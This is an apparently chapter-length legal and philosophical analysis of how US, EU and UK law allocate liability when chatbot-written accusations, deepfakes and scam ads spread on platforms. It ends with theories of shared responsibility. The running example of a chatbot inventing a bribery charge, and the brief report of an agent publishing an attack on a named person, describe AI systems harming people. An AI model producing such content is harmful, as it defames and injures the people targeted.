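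American courts disagree about whether a platform is liable for what its software recommends. In 2021 Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended the video to her on its For You page. Her mother sued TikTok, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

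In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived much of the lawsuit against TikTok. About two months earlier, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only information from "another" provider. The court added that the result might have been different if Nylah Anderson had found the video by searching for it.

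*Suddeth v. Meta* (2026), the companion case to *Bouck*, had the opposite outcome. Scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in advertisements to suggest that they endorsed investments. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Judge Seeborg called the plaintiffs' complaint about Meta's algorithms "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because the scammers alone had chosen whose faces to use and what to claim. He relied on earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, which bind federal trial judges in California. Meta had sold the ad space, but payment, which creates a presumption of liability in Brazil, made no difference here.

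The two cases had different results because the courts disagree about the law. The facts also differ, but not by enough to explain the results. TikTok's software also chose among videos that other people had made, and Meta's advertising tools also decide who sees what. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit sided with the platforms in *M.P. v. Meta*, a suit by the daughter of a pastor whom the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Roof. The majority held that Section 230 protects ranking and arranging other people's posts because that is what publishers do.

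The Fourth Circuit's reading seems closer to the statute. A newspaper that prints a letter expresses something by choosing it, but the letter is still somebody else's, and Section 230 was meant to cover online publishers of other people's words. The Third Circuit's reasoning would be hard to confine to software. If choosing what to recommend is the chooser's own speech, then so is the big account owner's choice of a post to share, and the immunity that courts in California and New Hampshire have given to individual sharers would be in doubt. Critics of that immunity might welcome this, but the Third Circuit wasn't considering ordinary users.

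EU law largely avoids the question by requiring large platforms to manage the risks of their recommender systems, whoever counts as the speaker. In the Third Circuit, the councillor would still have to prove fault. Nylah's mother alleged that TikTok knew that the challenge videos were circulating and that children had died, whereas nobody at the platform had heard of the councillor when the recommender system first showed the screenshot about her.

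## What must platforms do under European Union law?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, exempts hosts from liability for what their users post, on certain conditions. It also imposes duties, such as handling complaints properly, that apply whether or not the host is liable. A platform that performs all these duties can therefore still owe the councillor compensation, and it can breach a duty even when the post in question is lawful.

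The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) mostly relies on other laws to define illegal content. A post is illegal if it breaks EU law, or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the bribery charge is defamatory under the councillor's national law, the Act applies to it.

### When a host is exempt

The exemption dates from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, three years before MySpace launched. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to stop member states from making services check every upload, because that would have held back a new industry.

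Article 6 of the Digital Services Act repeats the hosting rule from the e-Commerce Directive with few changes. A host is not liable for content it stores at a user's request if it does not actually know the content is illegal. When someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove or block the content. The Act sets no specific deadline.

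Article 6 doesn't make anyone liable. National law still determines whether the post defames the councillor and who must compensate her, and a court can order even an exempt host to take the post down. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. Without this rule, the exemption would offer little protection, because a host that had to inspect every post could hardly claim not to know about illegal ones.

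Only neutral hosts qualify for the liability exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has long described a neutral role as "merely technical, automatic and passive". A host loses the exemption if it takes a more active part that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. According to *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, an analysis by the law firm Matheson, such a host also loses its protection against monitoring duties.

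### From complaint to decision

Suppose the councillor lives in an EU country and finds the screenshot on a large social network. Before she complains, the network is exempt from liability if it acts as a neutral host, because nobody there knows about the post and nobody was required to look for it.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every host to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A councillor falsely accused of corruption in a post should explain in her notice why the post is illegal, give its exact web address and her contact details, and state that she is reporting in good faith. The notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Her denial alone may not be enough, because a corrupt councillor would also deny the accusation. A letter from the prosecutors saying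 that there is no case should be enough.

The chatbot's role may help her. Since 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has expected a host that receives a specific complaint of this kind to forward it to the person who posted the content, and to delete the content if that person doesn't answer. A blogger with a source in the prosecutors' office would have something to reply with, but the stranger has only a screenshot, and the anonymous user who prompted the chatbot has nothing better. The procedure was designed for human authors, but it therefore works rather well for an accusation written by a chatbot, as long as the host follows it.

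If the host removes the post, Article 17 entitles the stranger to a statement of reasons, which must set out the facts, the law or rule the post broke, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. The host owes the same explanation if it shows a post to fewer people or stops paying for it, so the owner of the big account would also get one if the host limited the repost. All but the smallest platforms must also run an internal complaints system, and users can take a dispute to an independent body, though its decisions aren't binding.

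If the host refuses to remove the post, it has to tell the councillor and explain her options, which include the same complaints system and a lawsuit. If her notice made the illegality clear, the host lost its exemption by failing to act and may be liable for the harm done after that. If the notice was too vague, she can still get a court order to remove the post, but probably no damages from the host.

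These rules make it safer for a platform to delete a reported post than to keep it. A platform that wrongly deletes a lawful post rarely faces serious consequences, while one that wrongly keeps an illegal post can lose the exemption. The right to reasons and an appeal only partly corrects this, because few people will take the time to appeal the removal of a screenshot. The bias toward deletion would help the councillor, but it would equally help an official who really had taken bribes.

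### Finding the copies

A notice covers the address it names, but a new upload of the same screenshot has a different address. Renate Künast, a German Green politician, has had this problem for more than a decade. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) traces it to a television discussion in 2010, when the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's surname wrong. Künast told him that integration begins with a German remembering people's names, and somebody turned this into a claim that integration begins when Germans learn Turkish. The fake quotation has since circulated on Facebook with her photo, in many variants and at many addresses (*BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*, Schebitz, 2026).

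Künast, who sued Meta in 2021, wants damages and wants the company to find and delete posts with the same meaning without a separate notice for each. She told the judges that a private person can't hire 30 people to search the world for such posts. Etteldorf of the Institute of European Media Law reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended the case in February 2025 to wait for the EU Court of Justice's ruling on a Romanian marketplace. The German court referred its own questions to the EU court on 27 October 2026.

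That court held in 2019, in a case brought by an Austrian politician, that a national court may order a host to remove equivalent posts, provided the host doesn't have to assess the differences itself. Künast is asking for more, because she wants her notice to create the duty without a court order.

Generative AI makes her request both more reasonable and harder to fulfil. A model can reword the accusation against the councillor a hundred times in a minute, faster than any victim could keep up with. But a filter broad enough to catch all those versions will also catch posts that quote the accusation to say it is false.

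### Personal data in an advertisement

The Romanian case, *Russmedia*, began on 1 August 2018, when an unidentified person posted an advertisement for a woman's sexual services on an online marketplace. It included her photographs and phone number, and she had not consented to any of it. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for the company on the ground that it was only a host.

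Russmedia had done what the notice system required. But on 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption does not remove duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It classed Russmedia as a "controller" of the woman's data, which made the company itself responsible for how others used the data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must normally refuse to publish the advertisement. It must also take measures against copying by other sites.

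The judges called Russmedia a controller because its terms let it reuse and modify the content for its own purposes, it accepted anonymous advertisements, and it set the conditions under which people saw them. The law professor Lorna Woods (2025) observes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that many other services do similar things, so the ruling could extend to ordinary posts. The ruling could also help victims of fake nude images, since a claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data even if it is false.

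*Russmedia* would help the councillor less, because the court's requirement to check advertisements in advance concerned data on the GDPR's sensitive list. That list includes health and sex life but not crime, which a separate article restricts. If the chatbot had explained her resignation with an invented illness instead of an invented prosecution, she could rely on the ruling more directly, although the invented prosecution would probably hurt her more.

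Techdirt said that the ruling made it "effectively impossible" to run a website with users' content in the EU. That seems exaggerated for classified advertisements, which a site can check before publishing, but the objection is more serious for a social network. Woods points out that the only obvious way to find sensitive posts is to scan all of them, and that the judges said, without explaining why, that this would not be general monitoring. Checking who is posting would also make it hard to preserve anonymity. And the judges relied on wording in the old directive that the Digital Services Act doesn't repeat, so their argument may not work under the Act.

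### When ranking counts as control

In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exemption in a case involving Coyote System, a French company whose driving assistance service lets users report what they see on the road. Coyote was challenging a French ban on passing on reports of certain roadside checks. According to the Court's *Information society services* (2026), a provider that uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order of priority it passes on users' information has control over that information, and so isn't exempt.

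Taken literally, that covers almost every social media feed. Matheson's lawyers read it more narrowly. They note that the judges cited the court's earlier YouTube ruling, under which a platform may recommend videos that match a user's preferences and remain neutral, and that merely sorting or indexing content is still allowed. In their view, a platform loses the exemption only if its algorithm sets priorities in the platform's own interest. But most large platforms rank posts to keep people watching advertisements, which clearly serves their own interest. FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, argues that the court gutted Europe's counterpart to Section 230 and still owes an explanation. The court should at least explain how the two rulings fit together.

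A month later, the court denied Google the exemption for videos by five YouTube creators that promoted gambling. The Italian regulator had fined the company over the videos. Google shared advertising revenue with the creators after examining their channels, including the main theme and the most viewed videos, and the court held that this gave it knowledge of the content. The owner of the big account may have a similar arrangement with X. If X reviewed the account before agreeing to pay, it might not be exempt for the "big if true" post. If it paid automatically, without a review, this argument would be weaker, which gives companies a bad incentive to pay accounts without reviewing them.

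The Frankfurt Regional Court applied the new approach to advertising on 17 September 2026. Unknown people had advertised apparently fraudulent investments on Facebook and Instagram, using the brand of the finance portal Finanzfluss and the name and picture of its founder, Thomas Kehl. Kehl explained why he sued in the interview *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher* (Scheibchen, 2026). The court found that the advertisements violated the personality rights of Kehl and the company, and it held Meta liable, according to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (Nicolas, 2026). The judges relied on the *Coyote* ruling and reasoned that Meta controls advertisements through its algorithms and advertising practices. The judgment is not final.

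The Californian judge in *Suddeth* had left Meta's immunity in place on similar facts, but the German judges treated much the same kind of software as the reason to remove Meta's protection.

Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that this punishes platforms for ranking content while the fraudster goes unpunished. Platforms don't look at each item they rank, so treating ranking as proof of knowledge would require them to know about everything illegal on their services. Johnson argues that fining or suing platforms doesn't deter scammers but does discourage useful software, including the targeting that lets a small business reach customers on a small budget.

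The argument about knowledge fails because the Court of Justice treats control as a separate ground for losing the exemption. The fraudsters also remain liable, and holding Meta liable gives it a reason to identify them, which a victim usually can't do. Meta also took money for these advertisements and chose who saw them. Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make a platform liable, since a claimant still has to win under the ordinary rules on fault and causation.

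Johnson's objection is much stronger for unpaid posts. If courts extend the Frankfurt reasoning to them, the host in the councillor's case could no longer argue that it didn't know about the post before she complained, even though it had no reason to single that post out among millions. The law firm Linklaters, in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, warns of a flood of claims over content that platforms can't realistically moderate. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, reasonably fears for freedom of expression. A platform liable for every false accusation its software recommended might stop recommending accusations, including true ones. A sensible limit would be to remove the exemption for what a platform sells or chooses to pay for, and keep it for the rest until somebody complains. The Court of Justice hasn't drawn that line.

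### Duties for very large platforms

Baneke and colleagues see a conflict between the demand for neutrality and the Act's duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform has to change its recommender system if the system creates serious risks, and the more it intervenes, the less passive it looks. Article 7 resolves part of the conflict, because a host doesn't lose the exemption solely for taking steps in good faith to remove illegal content or obey the law. Article 7 doesn't cover ranking posts for profit.

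Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires platforms to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. One measure it lists is prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic. This measure doesn't cover text, so it would apply to a fake video of the councillor taking an envelope of cash but not to the chatbot's news item.

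These duties concern a platform's systems, not single posts, so the councillor couldn't use them to get the screenshot removed. But enforcing them doesn't require proof of what the platform knew about any particular item. The Commission relies on them in its case over Grok on X and in its preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 against Meta.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram received billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess such tactics properly, detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, or give users adequate tools for reporting them, although the risk had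 stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Verification is a good answer to the complaint that platform rules spare fraudsters, because it makes fraudsters easier to trace.

Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That money wouldn't go to the victims, who would have to bring their own claims for compensation under national law.

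The duties also extend to harm that no single post causes. On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* raises the concern that people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them, which can damage their mental health. Each video may be lawful and have an ordinary human author, but nobody wrote the sequence. A regulator can examine the system that assembled such a feed, even though a defamation court would find no statement in it to examine. TikTok, like Meta, may still persuade the Commission that the findings are wrong.

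### Does the Act cover a chatbot?

The Digital Services Act applies to intermediaries, which carry or store other people's information. The provider therefore has a weak claim to protection for an accusation that its own model composed, and a stronger one if the user typed it in, as under Section 230. Connor reported that the Munich court ruled that the summaries in AI Overviews were Google's own content, which supports this reading.

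A chatbot in a private conversation also falls outside most of the platform duties. Under the Act, an online platform spreads information to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people, while a chatbot's answer appears on one user's screen. The chatbot's provider therefore wouldn't owe the councillor the procedure the social network owes her, at least for the answer itself.

But the same model can come within the Act in other ways. A service that lets users publish generated pictures in a public gallery is probably a platform with respect to that gallery. The company behind a very large platform or search engine must also assess any model built into it. A chatbot may itself be a search engine. A recital of the AI Act mentions chatbots that search, in principle, all websites and combine the results into one answer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had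 about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for a very large service.

The AI provider whose system composed the false accusation can therefore have fewer duties under the Act than the company that stored a picture of it. This helps the provider little in a defamation suit, because it has no exemption from liability to rely on, but a person who wants a quick correction has no guaranteed procedure for getting one.

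### Labels under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed duties directly on the makers and users of generative tools. For generators already on the market, the Digital Omnibus, which also contained the nudification ban, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to meet the requirement to mark their output.

Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that a model made or altered them. The marking must be as reliable as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Deployers, who use a system for more than private purposes, must tell the audience when content is a deepfake, though the rule is lighter for evident satire and art. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

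That last duty has an exception that bears on what Goffman called the principal. A publisher can leave AI-written text unlabelled if a human has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site that posted the chatbot's item about the councillor unread would have to label it. If the site checked the item and took editorial responsibility for it, the site would not have to add a label, but would then have trouble blaming the chatbot.

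In the councillor's case, however, probably nobody had to tell readers that the text was AI-generated. The anonymous user was probably using the chatbot privately. The stranger and the owner of the big account didn't use an AI system, since they only shared a picture of its output. The provider had to mark the text, but a screenshot discards any hidden data attached to a file. A watermark in the choice of words could survive, but software would have difficulty detecting it in a short news item.

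Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require platforms to look for the marks, and the marking measure in the Digital Services Act doesn't cover text, so platforms' duties don't fill this gap. A duty to check uploads, like China's, would help readers judge the screenshot if the mark survived.

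## What must platforms do under United Kingdom law?

The Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on online platforms, requires companies that run certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom enforces these duties by examining a company's systems, and doesn't rule on complaints about single posts. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-generated content shared by users falls under the same rules as content made by people.

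### What counts as a user's content

Most of the duties apply to "user-to-user services", where people can see what other users post. Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines user-generated content as content that a user generates, uploads or shares on the service and that other users may encounter through it. This includes anything the user generates or posts with software or an automated tool. The screenshot about the councillor therefore counts as user-generated content, even though no user composed the accusation.

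A bot can count as a user if it interacts with users' content and neither the platform nor anyone acting for the platform controls it. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which comments on other people's posts and has a private operator, would meet both conditions. This gives the agent no duties of its own, but the platform can't ignore its posts just because no human made them.

A platform's own bot doesn't count as a user, which makes Grok's account on X hard to classify. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises the question of whether the Act's safety duties cover the output of a chatbot that the platform controls. Someone who replies to a photo and tells Grok to edit it is probably using an automated tool, which would make the edited picture that person's content even though Grok's account posts it. A post that a platform's bot made without a prompt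 would be harder to treat as a user's content.

Emails, text messages and material from recognised news publishers are exempt. If a recognised newspaper had printed the chatbot's claim about the councillor, the platform would have no duties over a link to the article or a full copy of it, but a screenshot would not be exempt.

### Duties about illegal content

A platform must first assess the risks of illegal content on its service. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* then requires measures proportionate to those risks and to the provider's size and capacity. The strictest duties concern content involving "priority" offences, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Platforms must take measures to prevent people from encountering this content and to minimise how long it stays up. For other illegal content, the main duty is to take it down swiftly once the platform learns of it, whether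 from a report or in another way. The duties also cover the design of algorithms, so a platform may have to change a recommender system that spreads illegal images.

A breach of any of these duties can lead to the fines and court-ordered blocking that X risks over Grok, but Ofcom has said it is unlikely to ask for blocking routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

These powers do little for the councillor because the Act's section on *"Illegal content" etc* limits the term to content that amounts to a criminal offence, and libel stopped being a crime in England in 2010.

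The nearest crime is the false communications offence in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A person commits it by sending, without a reasonable excuse, a message they know to be false and intend to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. That audience can include people who see the message only because someone else forwards it, according to a guide by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row. A rival who knew there was no prosecution and posted the screenshot to hurt the councillor could be guilty. The stranger and the owner of the big account don't meet the knowledge requirement, because they believed the charge or didn't care whether it was true.

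Platforms must make this judgement themselves, and Part 11 of the Act sets out how. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. For content that a bot or other automated tool generated, the platform considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the tool, or of the actual controller if it knows who that is.

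This rule works well for a network of bots posting the same forged quotation ten thousand times, because whoever runs the network almost certainly knows what it is doing. It works badly when the person in control did not know what the software would write. MJ Rathbun's operator denies having read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it was published, and the anonymous user who asked about the councillor never mentioned a crime. The platform can assume that someone was in control, but it then has to guess what that person knew.

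If the councillor reports the screenshot and attaches a letter from the prosecutors denying that there is a case, the letter could end the host's exemption from liability in the EU. In Britain, the letter proves that the accusation is false, but not that the stranger knew this when posting it, so the Act probably doesn't require the platform to remove the post. The platform might still remove it under its own terms. Any fine would go to the state, and the Act gives her no claim for damages, so she would have to sue under defamation law, including the Defamation Act 2013.

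There is a reasonable argument for leaving accusations like this to the courts, since a platform can't easily find out whether a councillor took bribes and, as under EU law, would have reason to delete when in doubt. But a libel action is slow and expensive, and the councillor needs the post taken down while people are still reading it.

### The chatbots outside the Act

The councillor has even less help against the chatbot that made the accusation. In its statement of 3 February 2026 about Grok, Ofcom described the chatbots that the Act doesn't regulate at all. They are chatbots that

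- let people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users,
- don't search several websites or databases when they answer, and
- can't generate pornographic content.

A chatbot falls outside the Act only if it meets all three conditions. Even when a chatbot is covered, its provider may have few duties over a particular answer. If the chatbot makes a pornographic image in a private conversation without searching the web, the relevant duty is to check users' ages so that children don't see it, which doesn't protect an adult woman whose face is in the picture.

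These boundaries suited social networks and search engines, where the danger came from what other people had put online, but they work much less well for a model that composes the content itself. If two chatbots gave the same dangerous answer, the law might cover only the one that had searched for information first.

While the Crime and Policing Bill was in Parliament, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI, and they proposed a power to bring unregulated services within it. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can now extend the existing duties to "AI services", a term that covers any internet service able to produce AI-generated content.

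Ministers haven't yet used the power. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use it, which closes on 26 January 2027. It plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as tools that act on a user's behalf, which would include agents, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are consulting only on how to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

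The new rules will be easiest to apply to child sexual abuse material, because possessing it is a crime whether or not it shows a real event. They will be harder to apply to crimes that depend on intent. Encouraging suicide, for example, is an offence only if the person intends to encourage it, and when a chatbot does so in a private conversation, there may be nobody who intended it. Unless the regulations deal with this, providers could argue that some of the most harmful answers aren't illegal content. Because the power concerns illegal content, the invented bribery charge would probably stay outside the Act even after the gap closes.

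### Stopping copies of intimate images

Ofcom has gone furthest on intimate images, including deepfakes, that people share without the subject's consent. Sharing them is a priority offence, so platforms have to try to prevent it. In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes how software turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, so that the platform can compare new uploads with images already on a list. StopNCII.org, a database run by the charity SWGfL, lets people make the fingerprint on their own device, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone.

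On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme and warned companies to have hash matching in place by 30 September, when the measure took effect, or to show that they use something equally effective. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and was investigating the providers of two pornography sites, which it did not name (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Several other services had blocked visitors from the UK.

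Hash matching works well against amplification. Once a picture's fingerprint is on the list, a platform can easily block repeat uploads, whoever posts them. It is much weaker against generation, because a person with a nudification tool can replace a blocked picture with a new one of the same woman that isn't on the list yet. Someone also has to find a picture before they can add it to the list.

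The Crime and Policing Act adds a deadline for removing intimate images. Osborne Clarke reports that platforms must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid report, the same limit as in the US Take It Down Act, and that search services must stop showing it by then too. Disobeying a formal order from Ofcom to comply can be a crime. Ofcom promised in September to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes of practice should reflect the deadline.

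### What individuals can be guilty of

The Online Safety Act also created criminal offences for people who send and share content. These took effect on 31 January 2024, according to Antoniou, of the University of Essex. In England and Wales, people commit an offence if they intentionally share an intimate image of someone who hasn't consented, unless they reasonably believed that the person had. The law covers images that only appear to show the person, so sharers can't avoid liability by proving that a model made the image or by saying they thought it was real.

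A person can commit the basic offence without wanting to hurt anyone, though a reasonable excuse is a defence. Someone who shares the image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, faces a heavier penalty of up to two years in prison. Threatening to share one is also a crime if the person intends to make the victim fear that they will do it, or is reckless about causing that fear.

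Reposting a fake nude of the councillor is therefore far more likely to be a crime than reposting the bribery accusation. The owner of the big account would not commit the false communications offence by reposting the accusation if they didn't know it was false. With the picture, their guilt would depend on whether they reasonably believed that the councillor had agreed to its circulation, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that about an image from an anonymous account.

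The later offences of creating an intimate deepfake of an adult, and of requesting one, have a similar mental element. The person must intend to create or request an image of somebody who hasn't consented, and must lack a reasonable belief in consent, but needs no sexual or malicious motive. Someone who asked for a picture of an imaginary woman and got one that happened to resemble a neighbour would probably be innocent, because they never intended an image of the neighbour. Osborne Clarke notes that these two offences will also become priority offences, so platforms will have to work to prevent them.

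Under the Crime and Policing Act, Parliament has also made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating intimate deepfakes. Both companies and individuals can be guilty.

### The British and EU rules compared

| | UK: Online Safety Act | EU: Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Risk of content that amounts to a crime; a report of such content | A notice of content that breaks any EU or national law, including defamation law; for the largest platforms, also wider risks to society |
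| Who is bound | User-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography | Services that carry or store other people's information, with more duties for platforms and the most for those with 45 million monthly users |
| What the councillor can get | Probably no removal, unless the poster knew the charge was false and meant harm | A decision on her notice, with ways to challenge a refusal; damages only under national law |
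| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover |

British law allows larger fines than EU law but covers a narrower range of content. Platforms are also expected to look for some of that content before anyone complains. An EU country that required hash matching would have to show that comparing every upload with a list did not amount to the general monitoring that EU law forbids. For a woman whose fake nude photo keeps reappearing, the British approach may well be better, because the platform has to look for the copies. The councillor would be better off in the EU, where a well-documented notice can at least put the host at risk of having to pay her.

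## If responsibility is shared, how large is each share?

Regulators such as Ofcom decide whether a company met its duty, not how much of the councillor's injury each party in the chain is responsible for. A "share" could mean a share of the blame or a share in causing the harm. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, and some doubt that it can be divided. There are formulas that give definite numbers for each party's share in causing a harm.

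### Harm from harmless acts

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Luciano Floridi (2012) argues that good and evil can arise from acts that are each neutral or too slight to matter. He compares this to the way people can combine what they know. If one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the garage is empty, neither can say where the car is, but together they can work out that Jill has it. One of his examples of good arising this way is a bank card that gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 a customer spent. Along with other small payments, this helped to raise £3 million by 2007, though no single purchase was much of a good deed.

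In the councillor's case, the stranger and the owner of the big account were careless, but similar harm can occur when nobody does anything that looks wrong. Suppose the chatbot accurately writes, "Claims that she took bribes turned out to be false." A user posts the text, the platform's preview shows only the first six words, and the recommender system places the preview beside news of a real corruption trial. Thousands of people then believe that she is corrupt.

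Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that theories of ethics based on intention can't deal with such cases. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant the disaster. Floridi therefore starts from the person or environment that suffers the harm and works backwards:

1. Identify the harmful result.
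2. Identify everyone whose actions contributed to it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Use rules, incentives and social pressure to get a better result.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

The method imitates the training of a neural network, in which software traces an error in the output back through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it. The third step resembles strict liability, although Floridi is writing about moral responsibility, which may or may not lead to a legal penalty. Anyone who can show they weren't involved is no longer held responsible.

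Floridi's default answer is that everyone involved is fully responsible. He allows exceptions, and two Dutch court cases show how they work. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. The law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

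### Is it fair to blame people for what they couldn't foresee?

The obvious objection to Floridi is that holding people responsible for something they neither intended nor expected seems unfair. He accepts that some cases are tragic and that responsibility for them is unfair. In other cases, he thinks it is enough that everyone knows the rule in advance, since its purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish. Cyclists who know that all three will be fined can watch for a third rider.

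The first part is an admission that the objection is correct. The second relies on advance warning, which makes a rule fair only if people can act on it. This is convincing for cyclists, who can see the third rider coming and slow down. It is much less convincing for a user who asks a chatbot a question and cannot tell that a stranger will get hold of the answer.

Floridi partly accepts this, since he suggests that responsibility could vary with each person's ability to avoid the harm. That seems a better starting point than full responsibility for all. The owner of the big account would then have a larger share, because deleting a repost takes seconds. The provider would have a smaller share for the screenshot, since it can't remove a picture from other people's accounts, though it can still stop its chatbot from repeating the charge.

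Floridi also worries that his rule would make people too cautious. Careful cyclists might stop riding in pairs while reckless ones carried on. Similarly, people who check their facts might stop discussing local politics online and leave it to people who don't. His remedies include incentives for reasonable risks and extra responsibility for anyone who takes excessive risks, which reintroduces individual fault.

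### Taking part on purpose

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, also holds people responsible for more than they caused, but only if they meant to take part. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 1,000 aircraft and some 8,000 crew. Levine notes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that 999 aircraft would have caused just as many deaths. Each airman could say that he made no difference. Kutz (2000) warns in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* that if people answer only for the effects they produce individually, nobody answers for what they do together.

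Kutz's solution is the Complicity Principle, which holds people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong accountable for the whole of it, "independently of the actual difference I make", as Pauer-Studer quotes him in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Levine, who knows Kutz, explains complicity as responsibility beyond what people bear for what they directly cause. He thinks the airmen shouldn't be charged with homicide, but that one who dismissed the deaths because his own plane hadn't changed the total would be morally defective.

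The principle applies to the pro-Iran networks on X that ISD studied, at least if the people running the accounts were working together. An account whose reposts added only a few hundred views would still share responsibility for the campaign. The principle also applies to employees. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He considers the engineer complicit, no matter how sceptical the engineer is of the company's aims.

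People in that position tend to describe their work narrowly ("I only do the electronics"). Pauer-Studer criticises Kutz for relying on psychology to answer them, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would test whether a person's account of their job makes sense, given the rules and aims of the organisation they serve. By that test, someone who maintains the servers of an app that promises to undress any girl can't coherently call their job neutral technical support, however sincerely they believe it.

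But the people in the councillor's chain had no joint project. Kutz (2000), in *Problematic Accountability*, calls results like this "unstructured collective harms", with pollution as his main example, and accepts that they lack the usual basis for his principle. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds the principle attractive but argues that it needs expanding. As it stands, it makes the owner of the big account responsible for the stranger's post only if the owner meant to join in what the stranger was doing.

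### Degrees of complicity

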